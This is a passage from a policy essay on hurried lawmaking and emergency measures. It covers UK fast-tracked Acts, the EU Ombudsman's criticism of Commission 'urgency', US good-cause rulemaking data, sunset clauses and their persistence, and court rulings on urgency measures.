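| Output | Ministers legislate to be seen doing something, even if existing law would be enough |
| Output | The Act stays in force, and officials use it for purposes Parliament never considered |

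Speaking for the government, Baroness Royall, then Leader of the House of Lords, accepted that a fast bill gets less scrutiny and that outsiders cannot take part as fully as she would like. But she denied that fast laws are necessarily bad.

### Who is not heard

The Clerk of the House of Commons, its most senior official, told the committee that in the most extreme cases outsiders' ability to comment is "in practice non-existent". JUSTICE, a legal charity, still managed to write briefings and draft amendments for fast-tracked bills, but it warned the committee not to treat them as proof that the public had been able to take part. Charities like it have few staff, who must neglect other bills to deal with an urgent one, so a hurried bill can also reduce scrutiny of bills moving at normal speed.

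Haste also favours the people officials already know. In early 2024, when farmers were protesting in several EU countries, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed relaxing some of the environmental conditions attached to farm subsidies. It consulted the four main farming organisations and deliberately left out environmental groups, saying it generally knew their position. The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints against EU institutions, investigated and reported these details in *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025).

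Farmers could best explain which rules were burdensome, as the Commission argued, but the Commission also had to decide how much environmental protection its proposal would give up, and the farming organisations had an interest in that decision. Singapore's government made a similar choice when it talked to delivery firms but not riders before its footpath ban.

### Reasons and evidence

The farm proposal was one of three cases in which civil society groups complained that the Commission had used urgency to avoid its own procedure. Under its Better Regulation rules, the Commission normally consults the public on an important proposal and publishes an impact assessment, a study of the options and their likely effects. It prepared no impact assessment in any of the three cases.

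| Proposal | Date | Why the Commission considered it urgent | Progress by late November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tougher laws against migrant smuggling | November 2023 | Police needed more help from Europol, the EU's police agency, and leaders had promised action | Parliament and Council had not adopted them |
| Looser conditions for farm subsidies | March 2024 | Farmers' protests, some of them violent | Became law in May 2024 |
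| Lighter duties on companies to check their suppliers and report on sustainability | February 2025 | Weak competitiveness, and duties that would soon apply | Parliament had just agreed its negotiating position |

In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found that the Commission's shortcomings together amounted to maladministration. She accepted that the Commission sometimes has to act fast, as it did during the pandemic and after Russia invaded Ukraine. But she found that it had interpreted urgency too broadly and had not properly justified it to the public or documented its departures from the rules. In the company case, for example, an official used an email to pass on the decision to skip the full assessment. In the migration case, the responsible department never formally asked for an exemption, because "no planning of the initiatives" had taken place.

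Even the Commission's own departments had less than 24 hours over a weekend to comment on the company proposal, instead of the usual ten days, according to GRC Report's *EU Watchdog Warns Commission on Rushed Omnibus Process*.

The Commission replied that the Better Regulation rules are not binding law and allow exceptions for urgent cases. It also said it already had enough evidence, partly from the impact assessments for the original laws. The complainants found this odd because the assessment for the company law had supported the broad duties the Commission now wanted to cut.

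The Commission also argued that Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had confirmed the urgency of the farm law by passing it almost unchanged within two months. Their quick agreement shows that they wanted the law, but they could not have checked the evidence for it, because the Commission published its summary of that evidence seven months after the law was adopted.

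The migration case also weakens the claim of urgency, because neither law was in force two years after the Commission skipped the assessment. The Commission could have carried it out during the legislative negotiations, or even before making the proposals, and lost little time. The Ombudsman cannot overturn a proposal, and the Commission took until February 2026 to respond to her findings, according to The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman accuses EU Commission of cutting corners in urgent law-making*.

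### Clauses that could have waited

Officials are tempted to add measures that have been waiting for parliamentary time to a fast bill. Sir John Chilcot, a retired senior civil servant, told the House of Lords Constitution Committee that the temptation was "nearly irresistible". In September 1998, after a bomb killed 29 people in Omagh, Northern Ireland, Parliament returned early from its summer break and passed an anti-terrorism Act in two days. The prime minister, Tony Blair, said he was using the occasion to enact "long-held plans" to make it a crime to conspire in Britain to commit offences abroad.

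Sir Joseph Pilling, another retired official, defended this, arguing that it is hard to find time for a bill and that the measure was not very controversial. But Parliament has no good way to tell whether a clause is controversial if nobody outside has had time to read it. The supposedly urgent part of the Act made it easier to convict people of belonging to a banned organisation by relying on a senior police officer's opinion, but it had little effect. By 2009, prosecutors in England and Wales, and in Northern Ireland, knew of no case that had relied on this provision.

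Italy's freeze on hire-car licences became law in a similar way, in a decree-law whose real deadline concerned other rules. Extra clauses can also be used later in unexpected ways. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UK Parliament passed another anti-terrorism Act within about a month of its introduction. The Act included general powers to freeze assets, which ministers used in 2008 against Landsbanki, a failed Icelandic bank.

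### The Dangerous Dogs Act

British critics of hurried laws nearly always cite the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991. After a series of horrific dog attacks, the home secretary, Kenneth Baker, introduced a bill to eliminate pit bull terriers bred for fighting and to stop the import of three other breeds. The Commons timetable ended the main debate at 10 p.m., allowed detailed amendments until 3 a.m. and required the final vote by 4 a.m. Ministers said this gave MPs the "equivalent of two full days".

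Ruth Fox of the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, told the House of Lords Constitution Committee that poor drafting led to many court cases that more time could have prevented. Baker blamed the litigation on later amendments. The original Act required courts to order the destruction of banned dogs, with no appeal. He thought it worked well until Parliament relaxed this rule, which let owners go to court "endlessly" to argue about whether a dog was a pit bull type.

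Both accounts suggest that the definition was the weak point, because the law depended on a dog's type, which owners could dispute. Baker's solution would have made such disputes pointless, saving court time but also killing some harmless dogs.

Haste does not fully explain the problem with the Dangerous Dogs Act. Its definition survived a Home Office consultation the year before and a full examination by the House of Lords at the normal pace. When the committee asked the Law Society's witness for other fast-tracked Acts that had turned out to be redundant or unworkable, he could not name any. The Act was a bad law, but it is weak evidence that speed usually produces bad laws.

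### What comments change

Better evidence comes from US agency rules. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) examined a random sample of 1,338 final rules from 2003 to 2010. It estimated that agencies skipped the usual notice for 35 per cent of major rules, most of which affect the economy by at least $100 million a year, and for 44 per cent of the rest. Many of the smaller rules were routine, such as changes to drawbridge opening hours.

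The auditors then examined 123 major rules that agencies had issued without advance notice. Agencies had invited comments afterwards on 77 of them. By the end of June 2012 they had followed up on 51 of the 77, and had changed the text of 31 of those 51, mostly because of the comments. They had published no reply or follow-up rule for the other 26, although the public had commented on at least 15. One of the 26 defined a "pre-existing condition" for health insurance and had received 4,627 comments. Officials said that 4,100 of these concerned a single point and that the comments had shaped later guidance.

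So agencies changed 61 per cent of the rules they returned to. If none of the 26 neglected rules needed changing, the share falls to 40 per cent. Some changes were probably small, so neither figure is an error rate, but both suggest that outsiders could often have improved a hurried rule. Corrections can also be slow. In September 2009 the Department of Homeland Security issued a rule on screening air cargo, and in August 2011 it removed two requirements after receiving comments, which made the rule cheaper to follow. The industry could have raised the same objections before the rule took effect.

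GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2020) surveyed 52 offices at ten agencies, and almost all reported that comments had led to some substantive changes in their final rules. Offices have a reason to claim that they listen, so the count of changed texts is better evidence.

In the 2012 study, agencies claimed good cause for 92 of the 123 rules but described an emergency in only 19 cases. In 36 cases they said a statutory deadline left no time for comments, and in 31 a statute had already dictated the rule's content. Some rules fell into more than one group. Congress therefore caused much of the hurry, and in some cases the public had nothing useful to comment on. GAO did not assess whether the agencies were right to claim good cause.

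Agencies now almost always ask for comments afterwards. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) reviewed 128 major rules that agencies labelled "interim final" or "direct final" and issued without prior notice between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies requested comments on 99 per cent of the interim final rules and received some on 94 per cent. Fifty-five of the 128 rules responded to Covid-19. Outside the pandemic years, agencies issued two to ten such rules a year.

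The Trump administration has used the exceptions more broadly since 2025, according to *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026). The paper cites a finding by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, that about 31 per cent of final rules issued between late January and July 2025 skipped notice and comment. That is no higher than GAO's estimates for 2003 to 2010, though the two counts may not be comparable. Hart-Curran and Kranz have a stronger case when they object to what the rules did. In December 2025, for example, the Justice Department changed what counts as discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, without taking comments before or afterwards. It relied on an exception for matters relating to grants.

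A rushed rule can also take effect before a court can review it. Hart-Curran and Kranz point out that an agency may postpone a deadline for industry without consultation and lose in court later, after the companies have benefited from the delay.

### How much voters mind

Public engagement can "increase public support" for rules, according to ACUS's *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking Under the Good Cause Exemption* (2024). Political scientists have tested the related claim that people like a policy less when a president bypasses Congress to achieve it.

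Reeves and Rogowski, in *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action*, ran three survey experiments with a nationally representative sample of about 1,700 American adults. Participants read about invented presidential candidates who wanted to legalise medical marijuana, cut corporate taxes or send troops to Eastern Europe. One group read that the candidate would work with Congress to pass a bill, another read that he would "act without Congress", and a third read only about the policy.

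| Policy | Change in support for the candidate who would act alone | Change in approval of how he would handle the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Medical marijuana | −12 points | −19 points |
| Corporate taxes | −9 points | −12 points |
| Troops | −3 points (not statistically significant) | −6 points |

The figures compare a candidate who would act alone with one who would work with Congress. The share of people who thought the candidate respected the rule of law was also around 20 to 25 points lower when the candidate would act alone. The loss of support was largest among people who agreed with the policy, probably because its opponents already disliked the candidate. A government therefore cannot assume that its supporters will overlook the method. In a later experiment, Reeves and Rogowski (*Unilateral Inaction*, 2022) found that people disliked unilateral action even when the alternative was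 to keep the existing policy.

A larger study found no such penalty. For *Public Responses to Unilateral Policymaking*, Goehring and Lowande published their hypotheses in advance, then surveyed 4,350 Americans in September 2020 about 15 policies and two real presidents, Obama and Trump. Some participants read that the president had signed an executive order, others that he had backed a bill in Congress, and others only that he held a position. The method made no difference to the president's approval ratings, but people who read about an executive order were less likely to think that he respected the rule of law.

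The researchers contacted the participants again about a week later, reached just under half of them, and told them whether the policy had succeeded. Approval of the president's handling of the issue was six points lower among those told the policy had failed than among those told it had succeeded. Supporters and opponents reacted the same way.

The results may differ because of the candidates. People know nothing about an invented Candidate Jones except his policy and his method, so the method counts for a lot, but most Americans already had firm opinions of Obama and Trump. The study with real presidents is probably a better guide to what happens to a politician who acts alone. It also suggests that voters care more about output than process.

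None of these experiments tested haste itself, since a president can spend a year preparing an executive order and a legislature can pass a bill in a day. They also didn't describe an emergency facing the president, or ask people who would have to obey the policy whether they would accept it. A delivery rider who loses work overnight may judge the procedure more harshly than a survey participant reading about marijuana.

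### What delay costs

Much American rule-making without notice involves paying people. About 70 per cent of the 123 major rules in GAO's 2012 study concerned federal payments such as disaster aid and health care costs. A comment period would have delayed these payments, and most recipients would probably have preferred prompt payment to a chance to comment.

Delay can also let people get hurt. Baker defended the speed of the Dangerous Dogs Act by asking what people would have said if he had waited and a pit bull had killed another child at the end of July. If the bill had missed the summer, it would have had to wait for the next parliamentary session and could not have become law for almost a year.

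Governments can also lose legitimacy by waiting. After the IRA killed 26 people in bombings in Guildford and Birmingham in 1974, Parliament quickly passed new anti-terrorism powers. Pilling told the House of Lords Constitution Committee that the careful alternative would have been a committee that reported in late 1975 and perhaps a law in 1977 or 1978. He doubted that any home secretary could have proposed this at the time. Even Anthony Bradley, the constitutional lawyer who warned the committee about hasty laws, thought it valuable for a worried public to see the government and Parliament respond, though he wanted them to take enough time for proper thought.

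A company with a new technology may also plan to benefit from the delay. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017), by the law professors Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry, describes companies for which changing the law is an important part of the business plan. Such a company launches in a legal grey area, or against the rules, and grows as fast as it can. By the time officials have agreed on a response, it has customers and workers who will object to a ban, and it can ask them through its app to contact their representatives. Pollman and Barry call this growing "too big to ban". In 2015 New York's mayor dropped a plan to limit the growth of ride-hailing after Uber campaigned against it. The city council did not pass a cap until 2018, after most of the growth he had wanted to limit had happened.

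In these circumstances, a long consultation favours a company that launches without asking over a competitor that waits for permission. But the customers whom the company mobilises also have a legitimate interest as members of the public, and some learned that they wanted the service only because it launched. If a city acts before anyone has tried the service, it hears mostly from people who fear it.

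David Collingridge described the underlying problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, a government can change its course easily but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

The Collingridge dilemma, which defenders of early action often cite, only partly supports haste. Governments know least about a technology early on, so their first rules are likely to be wrong. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. A quick rule follows that advice only if officials can easily reverse it. Otherwise the rule itself becomes locked in, as the technology might have been.

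### A worked comparison

A simple calculation can show when acting quickly is better than waiting. Suppose a city is worried about delivery robots that knock people over on its pavements. It can pass a rule tonight or consult for four months first. The figures that follow are invented.

The rule would prevent £100,000 of harm a month, after subtracting its ordinary costs, so consulting costs £400,000. But there is a 25 per cent chance that tonight's draft contains an error that a consultation would catch. For example, it might accidentally ban the robots that carry medicines from a hospital to patients' homes, which would cost £80,000 a month until the council corrected it. Haste pays if

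*h* × *T* > *p* × (*c* × *D* + *K*)

Here *h* is the monthly harm that the rule would prevent, *T* is the consultation's length in months, and *p* is the probability of an error that the consultation would catch. The error does *c* in harm each month for the *D* months before the council corrects it. *K* is any damage that remains after the correction.

If the council corrects the mistake in five months, the expected cost of rushing is 25 per cent of £400,000, or £100,000, which is much less than the cost of consulting. If the correction takes four years, the expected cost is £960,000 and consulting is cheaper. The two options cost the same if the correction takes 20 months.

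Irreversible damage changes the result. If the medicine service goes out of business during the five months, a permanent loss of £2 million, the expected cost of rushing rises to £600,000, and consulting becomes cheaper even though the council corrects the rule quickly. Harm from waiting can also change the result. If robot companies use the four months to build depots that later cost £1 million to remove, consulting costs £1.4 million, and rushing is cheaper even if the council takes four years to correct its mistake.

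| | Cost of consulting | Expected cost of rushing | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error corrected in 5 months | £400,000 | £100,000 | Rush |
| Error corrected in 48 months | £400,000 | £960,000 | Consult |
| Error corrected in 5 months, but a service closes for good | £400,000 | £600,000 | Consult |
| Error corrected in 48 months, but waiting lets companies build depots | £1,400,000 | £960,000 | Rush |

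The city could also consult for less than four months. A two-week consultation would cost about £50,000 in harm from the delay. If it caught half of the errors and corrections took 20 months, the remaining risk of error would cost £200,000. The total would be £250,000, compared with £400,000 for either rushing or consulting for four months. Similarly, several witnesses told the House of Lords Constitution Committee that bills often move through Parliament faster than the reason for urgency requires. A 2008 Act on anonymous witnesses took about six weeks from the court ruling that prompted it. The Law Society praised the Act because there was time for a limited consultation, which the society thought had improved the law, but JUSTICE still thought it was badly drafted.

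The calculation covers only the rule's results. Patients who relied on the medicine robots had no say in the rule, so they have a reason to complain even if it turns out well. If they or the robot companies consider the rule unfair and ignore it, it will prevent less harm than the council expected.

A council that wants to act fast usually also supplies the estimate of harm, and its evidence may be as thin as the Indian central bank's evidence for its crypto circular. If the real harm is close to zero, even a small chance of a serious mistake is enough reason to consult first.

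## Do temporary measures become permanent?

The harm from a hurried mistake depends largely on how long the mistake lasts. Governments often make urgent measures temporary to limit this harm, and critics reply that temporary measures rarely end. Few researchers have tested either claim on technology rules, but lawyers and political scientists have studied temporary laws on other subjects, especially terrorism.

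### Why legislators pass temporary laws

If legislators do nothing, a temporary law ends, while a permanent law with the same text continues. Passing any law takes time and bargaining, so this default often decides whether a law stays in force, as Gersen (2007) pointed out in *Temporary Legislation*.

Gersen, an American law professor, found two main reasons for setting an end date. The first is that legislators can return to the subject when they know more. Alexander Hamilton defended the two-year limit on army funding in the US constitution partly because it would oblige Congress to think again and vote in public. The second reason is that legislators keep more control over a temporary law, because those who want to keep it have to win a new vote. In the first Congress, Elbridge Gerry objected to a tax law without an end date because the president or a single chamber could later block its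 repeal.

Gersen thought temporary laws especially suitable for newly recognised risks, when legislators know least. He conceded that they may be easier to pass, and that legislators may examine a renewal less carefully than a new law. In that case, a bad policy could last longer if it began as temporary. Kysar (2011), writing in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*, doubted that end dates usually give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

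Some temporary American laws have expired, and others have become permanent. Congress banned some assault weapons for ten years in 1994 and let the ban lapse in 2004. All but one of the early American riot acts expired after one to three years. But in 1998 Congress temporarily barred states from taxing internet access, which was then a new technology. It extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016.

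### How often temporary laws end

Individual examples cannot show whether temporary measures more often expire or become permanent. The best count comes from Israel, where most of the temporary laws studied in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) had expired. Temporary laws rose from 3.49 per cent of the laws passed by the first Knesset, Israel's parliament, to 15.41 per cent in the nineteenth, which sat from 2013 to 2015.

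This contradicts the usual view that temporary laws persist, but a law may expire simply because it covered a single year or achieved its purpose. Bar-Siman-Tov also found that legislators' practice differs greatly from the theory that they use temporary laws as experiments. In Shomrim's *The political turmoil*, an Israeli news report, he explained that governments sometimes use temporary laws to get past disagreements among their own members. A coalition partner who accepted a law only because it was temporary has a reason to let it expire.

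McGarrity, Gulati and Williams (2013), in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws*, examined whether sunset clauses had improved scrutiny of anti-terrorism laws before they passed and led to serious review afterwards. At the time, only two Australian federal anti-terrorism laws contained such a clause. Blackbourn (2016), in *Do sunset clauses work?*, examined two Australian and three British anti-terrorism laws. She inferred from the parliamentary debates that members had wanted a second look at laws they had often passed in haste during a crisis. She concluded that the clauses rarely ended the powers and did not help parliaments hold governments to account.

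One of the Australian laws, from 2003, let the domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, question people who might know something about terrorism and hold them for up to seven days, even if nobody suspected them of a crime. Parliament had debated the powers for 15 months, and the opposition agreed to them only after the government added a three-year limit, which Blackbourn and McGarrity (2016) call a political "spoonful of sugar" in *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security*.

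In 2005 a parliamentary committee found ASIO's questioning and detention powers useful but wrote that they "should not be seen as a permanent part of the Australian legal landscape". It recommended a five-year extension and the government chose ten, according to a later report by the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security. In 2012 Bret Walker, the official who reviewed Australia's security laws, found that questioning worked but that no situation, real or hypothetical, called for detention. ASIO had never asked to detain anyone. Parliament nevertheless extended both powers in 2014 and ordered two more reviews. In 2020 it abolished detention and lowered the minimum age for questioning from 16 to 14.

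Because of the end date, the government had to keep returning to Parliament, and detention eventually ended. However, members could ignore a review they disliked and commission another, so the deadline led to many reports that nobody had to act on.

### The Prevention of Terrorism Act

Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, eight days after the IRA bombings in Birmingham. The Act allowed the police to hold suspects for up to seven days without charge, and ministers to exclude people from Great Britain. It was to last six months, but Parliament renewed it. Parliament then passed new versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989, and kept "Temporary Provisions" in each title. The Terrorism Act 2000 replaced them with permanent law, more than 25 years after the first vote.

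The last step was much more careful than the first. A senior judge, Lord Lloyd, had reported in 1996 on whether Britain needed permanent powers, and the government had consulted the public on its plans. The power to exclude people was dropped. Critics can still fairly say that the 1974 Act postponed the debate in Parliament by a quarter of a century.

### Do emergency powers ratchet upward?

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the American economist Robert Higgs argued that government grows like a ratchet. During a war or a depression, it takes on new powers and spends more. Afterwards it gives up some of the new powers and spending, but not all, so the next crisis starts from a higher level. Higgs also thought that people's beliefs change as they get used to a larger government. Civil libertarians apply the same idea to emergency laws that restrict rights.

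In *Accommodating Emergencies*, Posner and Vermeule (2003) criticise the view that constitutional rules should stay equally strict in an emergency. The ratchet theory, which holds that emergency powers tend to outlast the emergency, is an objection to their position, but they argue that it lacks a convincing mechanism. Voters and legislators can see when a danger has passed, so it is unclear why they could not take the powers back, and governments have rolled back many of them. People may come to accept a restriction, but they may also grow tired of it. If a power lasts because it has proved useful, its survival may be a good thing.

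The two sides are partly arguing about different things. If a parliament passes ten emergency laws and eight lapse, most of the laws were temporary, but the government still has two powers it did not have before. The Israeli count therefore does not refute Higgs. A power's survival shows that the process went wrong only if legislators would have refused it after proper thought.

Vermeule (2008), in *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7*, examined three laws passed within a year of a terrorist attack: the American authorisation of military force of September 2001, the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance powers, and Britain's Terrorism Act 2006. Executives usually gain power after an attack, but he saw no reason to think that they systematically gain more than a rational legislature would give them. The Volokh Conspiracy's comment on the essay, *Vermeule on Emergency Lawmaking*, added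 that emergency laws can provoke a correction, as when Congress wrote new privacy protections into the Patriot Act on renewing it in 2006.

Wars also differ from most other emergencies because they end on a known date. Australia's wartime legal measures stopped when the fighting did, but a campaign against terrorism has no obvious last day. New technologies such as e-scooters are closer to terrorism in this respect, so a rule meant to last only until the problem passes could last as long as the product.

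### What became of the hurried technology rules

The table lists the main measures against scooters, ride-hailing cars, drones and cryptocurrency described earlier, together with Britain's hurried permission for scooter trials.

| Measure | Stated term | Actual term | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beverly Hills scooter ban, 2018 | Six months | Unclear | Unclear |
| Singapore footpath ban, 2019 | None | In force in 2026 | Parliament appears to have written it into the statute in 2020 |
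| British scooter trials, 2020 | Until November 2021 | Until at least May 2028 | Ministers renewed them five times |
| Italian freeze on hire-car licences, 2018 | Until a register worked | Five and a half years | Constitutional Court struck it down |
| New York licence cap, 2018 | One year | Over seven years by February 2026 | Licensing commission continued it by ordinary rule |
| US drone registration, 2015 | None | 17 months, then again from December 2017 | Court struck it down for hobbyists and Congress restored it |
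| US drone markings, 2019 | None | In force in February 2026 | Unchanged |
| Indian banking circular, 2018 | None | 23 months | Supreme Court struck it down |
| South Korean guidance to banks, 2017 | None | Over two years before any statute | Parliament passed a registration law in 2020 |
| US survey of crypto miners, 2024 | One survey | Five weeks | Agency withdrew it after a court order |
| British Columbia pause on mining connections, 2022 | 18 months | 18 months | Cabinet followed it with a prohibition |

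Four of the eleven measures in the table had a calendar end date. Three of those continued past it, either by extension or through a new rule, and what happened to the fourth is unclear. Three of the eleven measures are known to have ended for good, and judges played a part in ending each of them.

These well-known cases, however, cannot show how often temporary rules become permanent. Suppose a hundred cities each ban scooters for six months, and ninety let the ban lapse while ten extend it. Companies are more likely to sue over the ten, and reporters are more likely to write about them, so anyone who collects examples will find mostly bans that lasted. Newspapers covered the vote and the lawsuit in Beverly Hills, but the end of the six months attracted so little notice that it is hard to tell whether the ban lapsed.

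To estimate how often temporary measures become permanent, researchers would have to choose their cases before knowing how they ended. They could take every urgency ordinance on scooters, drones or ride-hailing that Californian cities passed between 2015 and 2020, every Italian decree-law that covered the same products, and every American interim final rule on them. These are listed in city clerks' records and official gazettes. The researchers would then check each measure after, for example, one, three, five and ten years, and record whether it was still in force or whether another rule had the same effect. Checking for other rules matters because British Columbia's order pausing connections for miners ended on time, but miners still cannot get a connection.

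Checking at fixed ages whether measures are still in force also avoids the common error of averaging the durations of only those that have ended. That average leaves out the measures still in force, which are often the longest-lasting. Because most laws stay in force for years, researchers would also need a fair comparison group, made up of rules on the same products that went through the ordinary procedure. They would need to count measures without an end date separately, because the government never promised to end them.

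The closest thing to a sample of rules not chosen for their notoriety is a 2012 study by American auditors. It found that agencies had not followed up on about a third of the hurried rules on which they had invited comments. The study measured whether agencies followed up, not whether the rules stayed in force, and few of the rules concerned new technology.

### How a temporary rule lasts

The simplest way for a temporary measure to become permanent is repeated renewal. An extension usually needs only a short document, while a permanent law needs a bill, time in parliament and a decision on every question the temporary rule left open. Britain's transport department has chosen the extension five times. The politics favour renewal too, especially in security, where a minister who lets a power lapse will take the blame for the next attack.

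Experiments suggest that ordinary people also prefer to keep a rule that is already in effect. Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020), in *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, asked 1,206 Jewish Israelis about letting the security service use physical force when interrogating Jewish terrorism suspects. When the policy was new, 59 per cent approved it. When it was already in effect and about to expire, 75 per cent wanted to extend it. It made no real difference whether the policy had run for six months or five years.

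Motsenok and colleagues attribute this to status quo bias. Some participants may simply have assumed that an existing policy had worked, which would be a reasonable guess because they had no information about its results. A legislature would normally have some of that information.

The experiments also tested whether the word "temporary" makes a policy easier to accept. People who saw only one version were about as likely to approve a permanent policy as a temporary one. But when another 395 people could choose between the two or reject both, 44 per cent chose a temporary version, 18 per cent a permanent one and 39 per cent neither. The temporary version seems to work as a compromise. Together, the experiments suggest that a rule that lacks support as a permanent law could still become one, if people accept it because it is due to end and later keep it because it is already in place.

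A measure can also last because its end depends on an event that never happens. Italy's freeze, for example, was to end only once a register was working. Constitutions have a similar gap, according to a post published by Temple University, because they cover how governments may declare an emergency in far more detail than how it must end. An event can be a sensible end point if it is certain to happen, or if somebody who wants the measure to stop can bring it about, but Italy's register met neither condition.

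Sometimes a temporary measure ends and an ordinary law or regulation takes over its content, as happened with the Terrorism Act 2000, the American ban on internet access taxes and British Columbia's pause. The drafters of the permanent version start from a rule that officials already know how to run. Opponents have to argue against something familiar, and there may be fewer of them, because a ban drives out the firms that would have fought it.

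Industries and their customers also adapt to a rule, so removing it hurts them. New York drivers who already hold a licence for their own car have good reason to oppose ending the cap, and Britain's rental firms depend on the scooter trials. Ginsburg and two other law professors used a temporary smoking ban in Champaign, Illinois, to study path dependence, in which an early choice lasts because switching is costly. They warn that people may have to pay to adjust twice, once when a temporary law starts and again when it stops, and that temporary laws may be of lower quality.

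Adaptation can be a good reason to keep a rule. If bar owners and smokers find after a year that they can live with a smoking ban, legislators have learned something they could not have learned from a consultation. But adaptation is a bad reason if the only people who adapted are those the rule protects from competition.

### Conversion and drift

A temporary rule that becomes permanent has not necessarily failed. If the trial period was meant to show whether the rule works, a rule that works should be kept. But somebody with the power to end the rule should decide to keep it, after reviewing how it has worked and hearing from the people it binds, rather than let it continue by default.

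By this test, Britain's terrorism law drifted for two decades before it was properly converted. South Korea's original guidance on crypto firms bypassed parliament, but the later registration law gave parliament a decision. British Columbia is a mixed case. The province used its pause to consult miners and First Nations, but its legislature never voted on the prohibition that followed. Congress did vote to restore drone registration, but only as a small part of a defence Act. New York's cap comes closer to conversion than its length suggests, since the commission has to publish regular reviews of its reasons.

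A good temporary rule can also stay in force without a decision to make it permanent. Parliament might well have made Britain's scooter trials permanent if ministers had asked, but ministers have kept extending them instead.

A scheduled review makes conversion more likely only if the review is serious. In *From anti-terrorism legislation to COVID emergency laws*, De Vries and Molloy conclude from the record of anti-terrorism laws that sunset clauses may restore democratic accountability, but only when accompanied by good, evidence-based reviews. Australia's review of ASIO's questioning powers began in 2023 and lapsed unfinished when an election was called in 2025. That September, Parliament extended the powers again, three days before they were due to expire.

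The Australian government also proposed in 2025 to make ASIO's compulsory questioning powers permanent. A parliamentary committee held a public hearing and made four recommendations for stronger safeguards in February 2026, according to a PJCIS release (2026). The proposal therefore got the open debate that critics of drift toward permanence ask for. The government dropped it in June after public opposition, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *ASIO's "Police State" Compulsory Questioning Regime Has Been Expanded* (2026), an account by a law firm opposed to the powers. In August Parliament renewed the powers for three more years.

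But the same bill increased the number of subjects on which ASIO can question adults from three to seven, adding sabotage and serious threats to the border, among others. The campaign kept the end date but did not prevent this expansion. A government that wants a wider power may find it useful to ask for it to be permanent as well, then drop that demand.

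## How do courts treat urgency measures?

Judges ended several of the measures described above, but rarely because the government had hurried. Challengers can argue that an urgency measure's makers lacked the power to make it, that nothing was urgent enough to justify skipping steps, or that the rule restricts people's rights too much. Which arguments a judge may hear depends on the country. American courts can examine an agency's reasons for haste, and the Italian and Spanish constitutional courts can examine a government's. British judges cannot review how Parliament passed an Act, though they can sometimes review what it contains.

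When a court strikes down an urgency measure, its reason affects what the government can do next. If judges find that there was no emergency, the government can usually make the same rule again through the ordinary procedure. If they find that the government lacked the power to make the rule, it needs a new law.

### United States: good cause

The federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many challenges to agency rules, reads the good cause exception narrowly. Its leading case is *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had tightened its limits on pollution from truck engines, and one manufacturer, Navistar, had not built an engine that met them. In January 2012 the agency issued an interim final rule that let Navistar keep selling its engines if it paid a penalty on each. Competitors that had spent money on cleaner engines sued.

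The EPA relied on all three grounds for good cause, and the judges rejected each one. They held that notice and comment is impracticable when delay would endanger people, but not when it would cost one company sales. The procedure is unnecessary only for a minor rule that the public would not care about, and Navistar's competitors cared a great deal about this one. It is contrary to the public interest only if it would itself do harm, for example by warning market manipulators in time for them to act. The FAA's 2019 rule on drone markings fits that last description well, because a public proposal would have revealed a place to hide a bomb.

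The same court also asks for evidence of urgency. In *Sorenson Communications v. FCC* (2014), the communications regulator had hurried out rules on captioned telephones for people with hearing loss because it feared that rising use would exhaust the fund that paid for the captions. The judges found too little evidence of a financial emergency in the agency's record, and they did not defer to its view that it had good cause. Some other appeals courts defer more to agencies.

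Agencies do win some of these cases. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the Washington court accepted that security officials could skip public comment on rules for revoking the licences of foreign pilots they considered dangerous. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court voted five to four to let an interim rule on vaccinating health workers take effect. The majority accepted that the need to vaccinate staff before the winter flu season was good cause, and did not think the agency's two months of drafting undermined this claim. The FAA made a similar argument about Christmas drone sales, but its evidence of harm was much weaker and no court ruled on it.

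Taking comments afterwards does not usually save an interim rule that lacked good cause. Since the late 1970s, appeals courts have reasoned that an agency is less likely to change its mind once a rule is in force. But later comments can support a valid final rule. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), agencies had issued interim rules that let more employers refuse to cover contraception, taken comments, and then issued nearly identical final rules. The Supreme Court upheld the final rules because the agencies had completed every step the law required, and the Court did not ask whether they had kept an open mind. This protection requires a final rule, which the FAA has not issued for drone registration.

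### SEC v. Sloan and repeated ten-day orders

When an emergency power has a time limit, officials may try to avoid it by using the power repeatedly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, could suspend trading in a share for up to ten days without a hearing. It stopped trading in Canadian Javelin's shares from November 1973 to January 1975 by issuing consecutive ten-day orders. Samuel Sloan, a trader who owned 13 of the shares, sued and argued his own case before the Supreme Court.

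In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that the SEC could not issue one ten-day trading suspension after another on the basis of a single set of circumstances. The SEC had argued that investors sometimes needed longer protection and that it had used the power this way for decades. The Court replied that Congress had given the SEC a separate power to suspend a share for up to a year, but only after notice and a hearing, and that repeated ten-day orders would let it avoid that hearing.

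*Sloan* helps only where a legislature has written a limit into the law. The British regulations on e-scooter trials have no end date, so ministers broke no statutory limit by extending the trials five times. California law limits a land-use moratorium to about two years in total, so a city that kept renewing one on the same facts would be in a position like the SEC's in *Sloan*.

### Italy: necessity and unrelated rules

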